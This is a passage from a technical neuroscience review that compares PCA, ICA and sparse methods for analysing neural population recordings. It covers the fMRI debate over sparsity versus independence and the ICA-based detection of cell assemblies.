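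Evidence from outside the decomposition is more persuasive than another shuffle control. In *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a method built to find rotations and identified a rotating mode in the cortex of resting mice. They then gave a cue at random times. The phase of the rotation when the cue arrived predicted whether the mouse would pull a lever, which would not be expected if the rotation were an artefact of smoothness.

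### Do spread-out weights reflect the brain or the method?

PCA gives nearly every neuron a nonzero weight regardless of the circuit's structure, so widespread weights are not evidence of a widespread signal. The shape of the weight distribution is more informative. If only one group of cells carried a component, a histogram of the weights might show one peak at zero and another at a larger value.

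Kobak and colleagues looked for such groups in four datasets: 832 and 956 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, and 437 and 214 from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats. They fitted demixed components to labelled task variables and examined the encoder weights of the first 15. The distribution of each component's weights had a single peak at zero. They then treated each neuron as a point in the 15-dimensional space of its weights and applied density-peak clustering, which chooses cluster centres that lie in dense regions and far from any denser point. It found one cluster in each dataset, and a Gaussian mixture method gave similar results. They concluded that each neuron resembles a random combination of the components.

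The result doesn't depend on how the axes are rotated, because rotation leaves the distances between neurons unchanged. But the test was coarse, because the algorithm measured the density of neurons with a Gaussian kernel whose standard deviation was 0.1, close to a typical neuron's distance from the centre of the 15-dimensional space. That distance is about 0.13 if the squared weights of each component add up to one, since a typical weight among 832 neurons is then about 0.035. The test would have revealed large, well-separated groups, but it could have merged a group of thirty cells with the neurons near the centre.

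Lin, Nieder and Jacob (2023) reported groups of about that size in *The neuronal implementation of representational geometry in primate prefrontal cortex*. They analysed 467 neurons recorded over 78 sessions in two monkeys. The monkeys saw one to four dots, remembered the number through a delay, and compared it with a later display. On most trials, a second, irrelevant set of dots interrupted the delay. Lin and colleagues averaged the firing rates by condition and isolated the part that depended on the remembered number, which accounted for only 8.7% of the variance.

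Before looking for groups, they tested whether the neurons' weights had any structure. If neurons were random combinations of components, their weights would follow a bell curve along every axis. A Henze–Zirkler test, which checks for normality in several dimensions at once, rejected this for the weights on the first three principal components (P < 0.001). The weights had heavy tails, with many neurons near zero and a few far from it.

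Lin and colleagues then fitted components with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which favours sparse weights. They call this sparse component analysis. Zimnik and colleagues use the same name for a method that favours sparse activity instead. The three resulting components were active in turn while the monkey saw the dots, while it remembered them, and after the distraction. In these components, 36, 28 and 28 neurons had weights more than two standard deviations from zero, and they accounted for 88%, 82% and 87% of the sum of squared weights. If the weights were normally distributed, such neurons would account for about 26%.

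The penalty pushes small weights towards zero, so these percentages probably overstate the concentration. To check that the method was not creating the structure, Lin and colleagues made 1,000 substitute datasets in which the population activity followed the same paths but the weights were Gaussian. The real components had sparser weights than the substitutes (P < 0.001 for all three) and overlapped less in time (P = 0.003).

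Those substitutes do not rule out an explanation based on overall response strength. Some neurons may respond more strongly than others to everything, and a mixture of strong and weak responders has heavy tails along every axis, even if no neuron prefers any component. The substitutes blend all the neurons together, so they remove differences in strength along with any preferences for components. The best evidence against this explanation is that the groups barely overlapped. Any two shared at most three neurons, whereas neurons that respond strongly to everything should appear in several groups. Spiking properties that were not used to select the neurons gave mixed support. The third group held its activity over longer times than random samples of neurons did (P = 0.002), but the other two groups did not stand out from random samples.

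The two findings are more compatible than they seem. Lin and colleagues also found a single peak at zero and no separate clusters, so their weights would have looked like one lump in a histogram. It is still disputed whether neurons line up with particular axes. Running both analyses on the same recordings would help settle this. Kobak's four datasets should be tested for heavy tails along particular axes, compared with substitute data that keep each neuron's overall strength and randomise only its mix of components. The clustering test should be tried on data with an artificial group of thirty neurons added, to see whether it detects them.

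Orbitofrontal cortex is a harder case because other researchers report distinct cell groups there, whereas Kobak and colleagues found one cluster. In *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (2019), Hirokawa and colleagues trained rats on a task that combined perceptual choices with differences in reward. They clustered the neurons by response profile, without reference to any model of behaviour, and found groups whose profiles each matched one decision variable, such as confidence. Neurons that project to the striatum carried one variable in particular, the integrated value of the options. This link to anatomy makes the clusters less likely to be an artefact of the clustering algorithm.

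*Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* (Hocker, Brody and colleagues, 2021) also describes functional groups in rats. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* (Onken, Xue and colleagues, 2019) introduces a stricter test for whether groups exist. The test clusters the neurons twice, once by the variables each neuron encodes and once without reference to any variable, and measures how well the two groupings agree.

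The conflict may arise partly because these analyses measure similarity differently. A neuron's position in the space of weights depends on which variables it carries and how strongly. Neurons that carry the same single variable at different strengths lie along a line through zero, with the weak ones crowded near zero. Several such lines cross at zero and form a single density peak there. An analysis that compares only the direction of each neuron's weights, not their size, could separate the lines. The tasks also differ, and neurons can differ from each other in fewer ways when a task has few variables.

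Some conclusions hold whether each neuron encodes one variable or several. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first assumed that each neuron encodes only one decision variable, and found that different layers of this area in mice favour different variables. They still found this layered organisation when they repeated the analysis with a regression that lets a neuron encode several variables.

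### What principal components support in practice

*From Signals to Trajectories* (Hadid, Abdelhedi and colleagues, 2026), a primer on PCA for recordings made from outside the skull, avoids the common term "latent space" because it could imply that the dimensions are hidden biological variables. Most sound uses of PCA rely on the subspace or the eigenvalues, without interpreting individual components.

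Dimensionality, for example, can be estimated without naming the axes. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, recorded more than 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex and found that spontaneous activity reliably encoded a high-dimensional state. Such estimates need a fair baseline, however. The independent random walks have a participation ratio of 2.5 only because they are smooth, and parallel analysis would not reveal this because shuffling the time points destroys the smoothness. Shifting each neuron's whole record by a different random amount, with the end wrapped round to the start, largely preserves the smoothness.

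PCA also finds only straight directions. Another essay in The Transmitter illustrates this with a newspaper article folded into a paper crane. PCA would find the crane's three dimensions, but the article is printed on a two-dimensional sheet that has to be unfolded to be read.

Denoising works because noise private to each neuron spreads over all dimensions. If 100 neurons have independent noise of equal variance, ten components chosen without regard to that noise retain a tenth of it. When the shared activity lies mostly in those ten dimensions, the reconstruction is much cleaner than the recording. But noise shared between neurons remains, and PCA doesn't separate it from signal. *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) describes cross-validated PCA, which addresses this problem in experiments that present the same stimuli twice. The method finds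 the axes from one set of responses, projects both sets onto them, and takes the covariance between the two projections as the stimulus-related variance. Fluctuations that differ between presentations contribute nothing on average.

Everything in a plot must share the same axes. Hadid and colleagues warn that components fitted separately to each condition or person can differ in sign, order and orientation, so the resulting curves are not directly comparable. Orthogonal projection onto shared axes can shrink the distance between two points but never increase it, so two conditions that are far apart in the plot are at least that far apart in the full population. Conditions that coincide in the plot may still differ, as they do in the three-neuron example when only two components are kept.

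## What does ICA look for, and why does it not enforce sparsity?

PCA left the stimulus and decision mixed in the three-neuron example because the dependence between s + d and s − d does not show up in their covariance. ICA uses this dependence. It looks for components whose signals are statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the others. ICA components are often sparse too, but the definition of ICA does not require this.

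### The model

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent component analysis*, start from two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to recover the voices without knowing the weights. In a neural recording, neurons replace the microphones and unknown sources of activity replace the voices. The model is

X = AS,

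where X is the centred data matrix, each row of S is the signal of one source, and each column of A is that source's encoding vector. A is therefore the encoder. The analyst knows only X and has to estimate both A and S.

This is possible provided that the sources are independent, at most one of them has a Gaussian distribution, and there are no more sources than dimensions in the data. The last condition allows A to be inverted, so a decoder D = A⁻¹ gives the signals as S = DX. The basic model also leaves out noise and ignores the order of the time points.

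Independence is much stronger than zero correlation. If two signals are independent, the average of any function of the first times any function of the second equals the product of the two averages. Zero correlation guarantees this only for the signals themselves. In the three-neuron example, (s + d)² and (s − d)² each average 2, so their product would average 4 if s + d and s − d were independent, but it is always 0. Hyvärinen and Oja use the same pattern of four points to illustrate signals that are uncorrelated but dependent.

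ICA requires the sources to be independent in the recorded data, which depends partly on the experiment. Ridgeway (2016), in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning*, gives the example of images that combine four shapes with four colours. If one of the 16 combinations is missing, shape and colour are no longer independent. Similarly, if a well-trained animal's decision d matches the stimulus s on 80% of trials, s and d have a correlation of 0.6. Standard ICA returns uncorrelated signals, so it cannot recover both.

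ICA leaves the sign, scale and order of the components undetermined. Doubling a source's signal and halving its encoding vector leaves X unchanged, as does flipping the sign of both. X is a sum over the sources, so their order doesn't affect it either. Analysts usually fix the scale by giving every signal a variance of one. A source's contribution to the recording is then the squared length of its encoding vector, which can be used to rank the components.

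### Centring, whitening and rotating

Most ICA algorithms first subtract each neuron's mean and then whiten the data, which means transforming it into uncorrelated signals that each have variance one. One way to do this is to compute the principal component signals and divide each by its standard deviation.

Whitening leaves only a rotation to find. Write the whitened data as X̃ = ÃS. Since the sources are uncorrelated and have variance one, the covariance matrix of X̃ is ÃÃᵀ. Whitening has made this covariance the identity matrix, so

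ÃÃᵀ = I,

and Ã can only rotate the axes or reflect them. For 100 neurons, this reduces the unknowns from 10,000 entries of A to 4,950 angles.

In the three-neuron example, the whitened signals are g, (s + d)/√2 and (s − d)/√2. The encoding vectors of s and d were 60 degrees apart in the original data. Whitening stretches the space to make them perpendicular, and a 45-degree rotation then aligns the axes with them. ICA can therefore recover encoding vectors that are not perpendicular, which PCA cannot do.

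Whitening also magnifies directions with little variance, including those that contain only noise. Analysts therefore often discard the smallest principal components at this stage, which Hyvärinen and Oja recommend to reduce noise and overfitting. But ICA can then find signals only in the subspace spanned by the components that remain. If an analyst kept only two components of the three-neuron data, they would lose s − d, and no rotation of the remaining two signals could separate the stimulus from the decision.

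To choose the rotation, ICA relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that a sum of independent signals usually has a distribution closer to a Gaussian than the signals themselves do. The least Gaussian directions should therefore be the unmixed sources. A common measure is excess kurtosis, which for a signal y with mean zero and variance one is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3,

where E denotes the average. It is zero for a Gaussian. It is positive for a signal with a sharp peak and heavy tails, called super-Gaussian, and negative for a flat or two-peaked one, called sub-Gaussian. If y = as + bd, with s and d independent and a² + b² = 1, then

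kurt(y) = a⁴ kurt(s) + b⁴ kurt(d).

The absolute value of this expression has its peaks where either a or b is zero, so each peak is a pure source.

The link between non-Gaussianity and independence is exact. Mutual information measures how much a set of signals reveal about one another, and it is zero only if they are independent. For uncorrelated signals with variance one, Hyvärinen and Oja show that

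mutual information = constant − sum of the signals' negentropies,

where negentropy is how far a signal's entropy falls below that of a Gaussian with the same variance. Making the signals as independent as possible therefore means making them as non-Gaussian as possible in total.

Negentropy is hard to estimate, so algorithms use approximations. FastICA, one of the two most widely used algorithms, starts from a random set of weights w on the whitened data x. Its kurtosis version repeatedly replaces w with the average of x(wᵀx)³, minus 3w, and rescales the result to length one. Each step cubes the share of every source in the signal and multiplies it by that source's kurtosis. Suppose the first guess is 0.8s + 0.6d in the three-neuron example. The ratio of d to s, ignoring sign, starts at 0.75 and falls to 0.42, 0.075 and 0.0004 over three steps. If the algorithm started exactly on the second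 principal component, the ratio would stay at 1, which is one reason to start at random. Once FastICA has found one source, it searches for the next among signals uncorrelated with the first. It can also estimate all the sources together.

Kurtosis is sensitive to outliers. Among 1,000 time points with variance one, a single value of 10 adds 10 to the average of y⁴. FastICA can instead use log cosh y, which grows much more slowly, so the same outlier adds less than 0.01 to the average. The algorithm then finds signals whose average log cosh differs most from that of a Gaussian, which is 0.375. The average is 0.434 for s or d and 0.389 for their equal mixture, so the pure sources are also further from Gaussian by this measure.

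Infomax, the other common algorithm, began as a neural network that maximises the entropy of its outputs. This turned out to be equivalent to maximising a likelihood:

log-likelihood = Σₜ Σᵢ log f(yᵢ(t)) + T log |det D|,

where yᵢ(t) is the signal of component i at time t, T is the number of time points and f is the distribution that the analyst assumes for the sources. The assumed f need not be accurate. According to Hyvärinen and Oja, it is enough for it to be super-Gaussian when the sources are super-Gaussian and sub-Gaussian when they are sub-Gaussian, but with the wrong type the results are completely wrong.

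None of these methods can separate the sources if more than one is Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian signals with variance one have a joint density proportional to exp(−(y₁² + y₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Any rotation of the axes therefore gives two independent Gaussian signals again, so the original axes cannot be recovered from the data. ICA can still handle a single Gaussian source, because once it has found all the others, only one direction remains.

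Real signals may be close to Gaussian, especially after smoothing. Hyvärinen and Oja show that applying the same linear filter to every recorded channel leaves A unchanged. A calcium indicator's slow decay is roughly such a filter if it is the same in every cell, so in principle it does not alter the encoding vectors. But the filter sums activity over time, which brings the signals closer to Gaussian and makes them harder to separate.

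### ICA on the three neurons

Each source in the example is +1 or −1, so the average of y⁴ is 1 and the excess kurtosis is −2. The equal mixture (s + d)/√2 is 0 half the time and ±√2 otherwise, so its excess kurtosis is −1. This is closer to the Gaussian value of 0, so FastICA recovers the three sources rather than the mixture.

| Source | Encoder on neurons 1, 2 and 3 | Decoder on neurons 1, 2 and 3 | Variance | Share |
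|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | (2, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 1)/6 | 12 | 75% |
| s | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −2, 1)/3 | 2 | 12.5% |
| d | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 1, −2)/3 | 2 | 12.5% |

The decoder for s gives weight to neuron 3, which carries no stimulus signal, because that neuron helps cancel g and d. The encoder shows which neurons the stimulus affects. An analyst who looked only at the decoder would wrongly conclude that neuron 3 is one of them.

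FastICA found these components using only the neurons' activity, but labels are still needed to identify which one is the stimulus. The result also depends on the example meeting ICA's assumptions exactly, since there is no noise and all combinations of g, s and d are equally common. When no independent sources exist, ICA still returns the least Gaussian directions it can find.

### Independence and sparsity as separate goals

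FastICA's success on s and d did not depend on sparse activity, since neither signal is ever zero. FastICA maximises the sum of the signals' negentropies while keeping the signals uncorrelated and their variances at one. Negentropy is positive for every non-Gaussian distribution, whether the signal is usually near zero or always far from it. One of Hyvärinen and Oja's examples uses two uniformly distributed sources, which are no more likely to be near zero than anywhere else in their range.

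A method that favours sparse activity has an explicit term for it, typically an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the signals' absolute values. In the three-neuron example, with g set aside, minimising this penalty gives the same wrong axes as PCA, the mixtures (s + d)/√2 and (s − d)/√2. Each mixture is zero half the time and has a mean absolute value of only 0.71, compared with 1 for both s and d.

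The two goals agree when sources are rarely active. Suppose s and d are each zero 90% of the time and otherwise take a positive or negative value whose fixed size gives each a variance of one. The pure sources now have both the most extreme kurtosis and the smallest mean absolute value.

| How often each source is active | Kurtosis, pure | Kurtosis, mixed | Mean absolute value, pure | Mean absolute value, mixed |
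|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | −2 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| One third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 10% of the time | 7 | 3.5 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

With signals of this kind, minimizing the L1 penalty recovers the pure sources if each is active less than about 59% of the time. Sources active exactly one third of the time are clearly non-Gaussian but have zero kurtosis, so a kurtosis-based algorithm can't separate them, although one with a better measure of non-Gaussianity can. An algorithm may therefore fail on independent sources because of how it measures non-Gaussianity, which became important in the dispute over brain imaging.

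### How ICA came to coincide with sparse coding

ICA's reputation for sparsity comes largely from research on vision in the 1990s. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field published a sparse coding algorithm that represents small patches of an image as sums of learned patterns, with few patterns active at a time. For a patch x, with the patterns as the columns of A and their strengths as y, it minimises

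‖x − Ay‖² + λ Σᵢ penalty(yᵢ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second discourages activity, for instance through |yᵢ| or log(1 + yᵢ²), and λ sets its weight.

Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, showed that this algorithm and Infomax solve essentially the same problem under different simplifying assumptions. The reconstruction error corresponds to Gaussian noise in the image. The penalty corresponds to a prior distribution for each strength, proportional to exp(−β × penalty(y)), where β sets how strongly the prior favours small values. This prior has a peak at zero and heavy tails, and it treats the strengths as independent. If there are exactly as many patterns as input dimensions and the noise shrinks to zero, only one set of strengths reproduces each patch, namely y = Dx. The reconstruction error disappears, and the quantity to minimise becomes,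 on average over the patches,

β Σᵢ penalty(yᵢ) − log |det D|.

This is the Infomax likelihood with its sign reversed. The second term prevents the algorithm from reducing the penalty by shrinking all the signals. If the data are white and D can only rotate them, that term is constant and the sparsity penalty alone determines the axes.

The penalty comes from the assumed distribution of the sources. Standard Infomax assumes a logistic distribution, which is super-Gaussian. In the three-neuron example, this assumption gives s + d and s − d a higher likelihood than s and d, even when each signal is optimally scaled. A sub-Gaussian assumption reverses the preference. Ridgeway accordingly treats "sparse ICA" as one type of ICA.

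Natural images suit the super-Gaussian assumption well. In *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, Bell and Sejnowski (1997) trained Infomax on 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes. Most of the 144 learned filters responded to edges at a particular place and angle, much as simple cells in the visual cortex do. PCA filters covered the whole patch with waves, and another whitening method gave filters centred on single pixels. All three methods produced uncorrelated outputs, so decorrelation alone could not explain the edge filters. The ICA outputs were also the most sparsely distributed of the three, which shows that edges occur rarely in images and that an algorithm which assumes rare events can find them.

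The equivalence no longer holds when there is noise or when there are more patterns than input dimensions. Sparse coding can then set small strengths to exactly zero, whereas an ICA signal is always a weighted sum of the inputs, so it fluctuates with their noise. *Biologically plausible deep learning* (Illing, Gerstner and Brea, 2019) notes that ICA cannot have more components than input dimensions, but sparse coding has no such limit.

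### The dispute over brain imaging

Researchers have argued most directly over sparsity and independence in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small volumes of the brain called voxels. Because there are usually far more voxels than time points, most analysts use spatial ICA, which makes the components' maps over voxels independent instead of their signals over time. A sparse component here is one whose map includes few voxels, which corresponds to sparse weights.

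Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, argued that Infomax and FastICA work on fMRI because they are good at finding sparse components rather than independent ones. The two explanations are hard to tell apart. If two independent maps each cover 5% of the brain, they should overlap in 0.25% of it, so two maps of that size with no overlap are only slightly dependent.

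To separate the explanations, Daubechies and colleagues simulated two maps on a grid of 100 by 100 voxels. Each had a rectangular active region, with values centred on 2 inside it and −1 outside. One rectangle covered 15% of the grid and the other 20%. When they overlapped in 3% of the grid, the maps were independent, yet both algorithms failed to separate them in one version of the test. When the second rectangle was moved clear of the first, the maps became dependent, and both algorithms succeeded. A more flexible ICA algorithm, which learned the distributions from the data, separated the independent maps but failed on the dependent ones.

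The researchers then varied the size of the rectangles. When the rectangles covered 4% and 5% of the grid, both algorithms succeeded at every degree of overlap. When they covered about half the grid, FastICA did best when the maps were independent, and Infomax succeeded only when they hardly overlapped. Daubechies and colleagues concluded that sparsity mattered much more than independence.

In *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied that changing the size of a rectangle also changes the distribution of values in the map. With medium and large rectangles, the distribution had two peaks and a kurtosis close to zero. Standard Infomax assumes a single peak with heavy tails, and the version of FastICA in the study relied on kurtosis. Both algorithms therefore had the wrong settings for these sources,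 regardless of sparsity.

Calhoun and colleagues repeated the simulation with sources that were always independent, averaging over 100 sets of sources with random mixing matrices. They added a version of Infomax for sub-Gaussian sources and an algorithm called ICA-EBM, which can handle both sub-Gaussian and super-Gaussian sources. They also added an active region that filled nearly the whole map. The table gives the separation error, where 0 is perfect and anything below 0.1 counts as good.

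| Active region | Kurtosis of the two sources | Standard Infomax | FastICA | Sub-Gaussian Infomax | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Calhoun and colleagues stress the last row, in which standard Infomax and FastICA did best on the very large regions, although these maps were the least sparse by the original study's definition. This argument is weaker than it looks because, as Calhoun and colleagues explain, sparsity depends on which value counts as inactive. A map that is active almost everywhere is sparse if deviations are measured from the active level, because only the few background voxels deviate from it.

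The large regions provide better evidence. About half of each map is active, so the maps aren't sparse relative to any baseline, yet ICA-EBM and sub-Gaussian Infomax separated the sources almost perfectly. This shows that ICA does not need sparsity. But standard Infomax had an error of 0.92 on the same independent sources, so the title of the reply is too strong for that algorithm. Standard Infomax is built to favour heavy-tailed signals and can miss sources with other distributions, even if they are perfectly independent.

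Daubechies and colleagues also gave an example in which both algorithms separated two components that they described as Gaussian and sparse. Calhoun and colleagues showed that each source was a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails. The kurtosis values were 3.1 and 3.5, so ICA should have been able to separate the sources without relying on sparsity. Sparsity had seemed to be the only explanation left because ICA cannot separate Gaussian sources.

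The original study also included an experiment, which the reply did not rerun, in which three volunteers watched two flickering wedges, each covering a third of a disk. The wedges either did not overlap, overlapped by the amount that would make them independent within the disk, or overlapped more. The amount of overlap had little effect on how well ICA recovered the two activity maps. Accuracy usually improved when the analysis covered more of the brain, which made the active area a smaller fraction of the area analyzed. Daubechies and colleagues took this as evidence for sparsity. But a smaller active fraction also tends to give a map heavier tails, so the experiment has the same confound as the rectangles.

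Both sides agree that ICA can succeed on dependent sources and fail on independent ones, although Calhoun and colleagues say that specialists already knew this. A successful ICA is therefore not evidence that the brain contains independent sources. Daubechies and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people viewed faces, houses and other objects, which evoke heavily overlapping activity patterns. After they grouped the data by category, ICA maps identified what a person was viewing with 82% accuracy using FastICA and 89% using Infomax, compared with 96% for the original analysis.

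Their broader claim, that ICA selects for sparsity instead of independence, is partly true of particular algorithms with particular default settings, but not of ICA in general. Many researchers still use those algorithms and settings. *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still recommends Infomax and FastICA for exploratory fMRI work, but warns that they may be less reliable when components overlap. More flexible algorithms avoid part of the problem because they don't fix the shape of the sources' distributions in advance.

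### Sparse activity and sparse weights

In neural recordings, sparse activity and sparse weights can occur separately. A brief burst of alertness that affects every neuron has sparse activity but nonzero weights on all the neurons. A stimulus signal that is always +1 or −1 but affects only two neurons out of a hundred has sparse weights, but its activity is not sparse because it is never zero.

ICA guarantees neither sparse weights nor sparsely active signals. When it makes the signals' time courses independent of one another, as in the three-neuron example, it constrains the weights only as needed to unmix the signals. In that example, the encoders for s and d each have a zero because each of those sources does not affect one neuron, but all three decoders use every neuron. Spatial ICA would instead make the weights independent of one another across cells. With a super-Gaussian assumption,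 this often favours weights concentrated on few cells, but it does not constrain how often the signals are active.

An analyst who wants sparse weights has to add a separate criterion for sparsity. Chen and Rohe (2021), in *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, rotate the leading principal components until most weights are small. They then shrink all the weights towards zero, which sets the smallest ones to zero, and repeat the process under an L1 limit on the weights. The rotation itself loses no explained variance. Like ICA, this method chooses a rotation, but it looks for sparse weights rather than independent signals, and the two goals may require different rotations.

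## What has ICA found in neural recordings?

Neuroscientists apply ICA widely to fMRI scans, and also to electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from the scalp. In recordings that resolve individual cells, ICA is an established way to find cell assemblies (groups of neurons that repeatedly fire together within a few tens of milliseconds) and to separate individual cells in calcium-imaging movies. ICA suits both tasks when the sources are rarely active, because their signals are then far from Gaussian.

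Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that neurons that often fire together strengthen their connections until activity in some of them sets off the whole group. He thought the brain used these groups, called assemblies, to process information. In *Sparse convolutional coding for neuronal ensemble identification*, Peter, Durstewitz and colleagues (2018) considered the evidence for this theory still inconclusive. An assembly found by ICA is therefore a statistical pattern that may or may not be an assembly in Hebb's sense.

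*Independent component analyses for quantifying neuronal ensemble interactions* (Laubach, 1999) is an early comparison of ICA with PCA for neural recordings. In simulations, PCA spread its weights over the whole population, while ICA identified the groups of neurons that shared inputs. Laubach also recorded 26 neurons in the motor cortex of rats performing a reaction-time task, and trained an artificial neural network to distinguish trials with short and long reaction times. The network classified 80.6% of trials correctly from ICA signals and 73.1% from PCA signals. Laubach concluded that correlations not captured by the covariance carry information about behaviour. But if both methods kept the same subspace, each set of signals could be computed from the other, so both held the same information. ICA may have done better only because its axes made it easier for the network to learn.

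### How the procedure finds assemblies

Lopes-dos-Santos, Ribeiro and Tort (2013), in *Detecting cell assemblies in large neuronal populations*, reviewed three methods based on PCA and ICA and combined some of their features into a procedure that is now standard. The procedure starts by counting each neuron's spikes in short time bins and z-scoring the counts. The correlation matrix of the neurons is then C = ZZᵀ/B, where Z is the N × B matrix of z-scored counts for N neurons over B bins.

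The next step is to estimate the number of assemblies. If all the neurons fired independently, every eigenvalue of C would be 1 in an infinitely long recording. In a finite one, chance correlations spread the eigenvalues out. The Marčenko–Pastur law, a result from random matrix theory, gives the range they should fall in:

(1 − √(N/B))² to (1 + √(N/B))².

The procedure counts each eigenvalue above the upper limit as one assembly. Lopes-dos-Santos, Conde-Ocazionez and colleagues (2011), in *Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis*, had already used this criterion on 56 neurons in the hippocampus and somatosensory cortex of a rat exploring a new object. They had about 118 seconds of data, or some 3,900 bins of 30 milliseconds, which puts the upper limit at 1.25. Three eigenvalues exceeded it, and two of the three assemblies included neurons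 from both areas.

The analyst then projects the data onto the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues and runs ICA on the resulting signals. Here, the projection would reduce 56 neurons to three signals. Analysts usually scale each component's weights to length one and choose the component's sign so that its largest weight is positive.

Finally, the procedure tracks each assembly over time. If wᵢ is the weight of neuron i and zᵢ(t) is its z-scored activity in bin t, then

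strength(t) = Σ wᵢwⱼzᵢ(t)zⱼ(t),

where the sum runs over all i and j that differ. Leaving out the terms with i = j prevents a single very active neuron from counting as an assembly. Suppose an assembly has two neurons, each with a weight of 1/√2. If both fire three standard deviations above their means, the strength is 9. If one fires six standard deviations above its mean and the other stays at its mean, the strength is 0. The component's ordinary signal, the weighted sum, is 4.2 in both cases. A drawback of using products is that two neurons firing below their means also give a positive strength, although the effect is small for neurons that are nearly silent anyway.

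### Assemblies that share neurons

PCA alone can find assemblies that share no neurons. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues simulated 20 neurons over 8,000 bins, with two assemblies whose members fired together at about six times their usual rate in 0.5% of bins. When the assemblies had four neurons each and shared none, each of the first two principal components tracked one assembly. When they had five neurons each and shared two, neither component isolated an assembly.

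PCA fails here because the two overlapping assemblies are interchangeable in the simulation. Apart from sampling noise, each principal component must therefore weight them either equally or oppositely. The first component gives positive weights to all eight neurons. The second gives positive weights to the three neurons that belong only to one assembly, negative weights to the three that belong only to the other, and zero to the two shared neurons. PCA mixed the stimulus and decision in the same way in the three-neuron example.

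ICA can undo the mixture because the assemblies are so rarely active. A signal that is on in 0.5% of bins and otherwise off has an excess kurtosis of about 195, and an equal mixture of two such signals has about half that. Background spikes lower both values, but the unmixed signals are still less Gaussian than the mixture. According to Peter and colleagues, Lopes-dos-Santos, Ribeiro and Tort showed that PCA can merge two assemblies into one component and gives shared neurons too little weight, whereas ICA correctly identifies each assembly's members, including the shared neurons. *Detecting neural assemblies in calcium imaging data* tested several algorithms on simulated recordings with known assemblies. ICA did well, and better than Promax, which rotates principal components by a different rule.

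PCA seems to mix assemblies in real recordings too. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues found four assemblies among 51 neurons recorded from three brain areas of a sleeping rat, and some neurons belonged to two of them. The first principal component mixed the activity of two assemblies, and the second mixed the other two. Their 2011 method separated the assemblies by clustering the neurons' weights, a step that ICA later replaced. The simulations are stronger evidence, because the true assemblies in the rat are unknown.

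### What the analyst chooses, and what goes wrong

The bin width determines what counts as firing together. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues recommend bins of up to 30 milliseconds, partly because neurons in the waking cortex add up their inputs over roughly 10 to 30 milliseconds. *Adaptive communication between cell assemblies and “reader” neurons shapes flexible brain dynamics* (2025) used 15 milliseconds, and *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity in dCA1 and medial orbitofrontal cortex* (2026) used 20. But no single bin width suits all assemblies, because *Cell assemblies at multiple time scales with arbitrary lag constellations* describes them at many time scales, including groups of neurons that raise their average rates together for much longer periods.

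Sequences are harder for ICA to find because it ignores the order of the bins. If neurons fire one after another over several bins, each bin contains only part of the pattern. Peter and colleagues simulated 20 neurons with three patterns spread over several bins, and neither PCA nor ICA recovered any of them. Their method, which is designed to learn such patterns, recovered all three. A wider bin can hold a whole sequence, but it loses the order of firing and includes more coincidences.

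The Marčenko–Pastur limit is reliable only when there are more bins than neurons, and it can miss weak assemblies in short recordings. Four neurons with a pairwise correlation of ρ have a true eigenvalue of 1 + 3ρ. In a large recording with N neurons and B bins, the measured eigenvalue rises above the limit only if the true one exceeds 1 + √(N/B). For 56 neurons, the correlation must exceed about 0.04 with 118 seconds of data and about 0.14 with 10 seconds. In simulations of 40 neurons that normally fired one spike per bin, Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues found that the count of assemblies was right only if members fired at least five spikes per bin when their assembly was active. With weaker bursts, the count was too low.

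The count can also be too high, because an eigenvalue above the limit shows only that the neurons do not fire independently, and arousal that affects every cell also produces one. In the equal-correlation model, 100 neurons with a correlation of just 0.05 have an eigenvalue of 5.95, while the limit is never above 4 when there are more bins than neurons. ICA would return this shared component alongside the assemblies. The law also assumes that successive bins are independent, so slow signals, such as those from calcium indicators, can push eigenvalues over the limit even when the neurons are unrelated. Shifting each neuron's record by a random amount and recomputing the eigenvalues gives a limit that accounts for this. The count matters because ICA can return quite different components when set to extract more or fewer of them, and extracting too many can split one source into several.

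Deciding which neurons belong to an assembly requires another threshold. *Disrupted-in-schizophrenia-1 is required for normal pyramidal cell–interneuron communication and assembly dynamics* counts a neuron as a member if its weight exceeds two standard deviations. The "reader" study uses Otsu's method, which divides the absolute weights into a high and a low group that differ as much as possible. It always finds a dividing line, even if the weights form one continuous spread.

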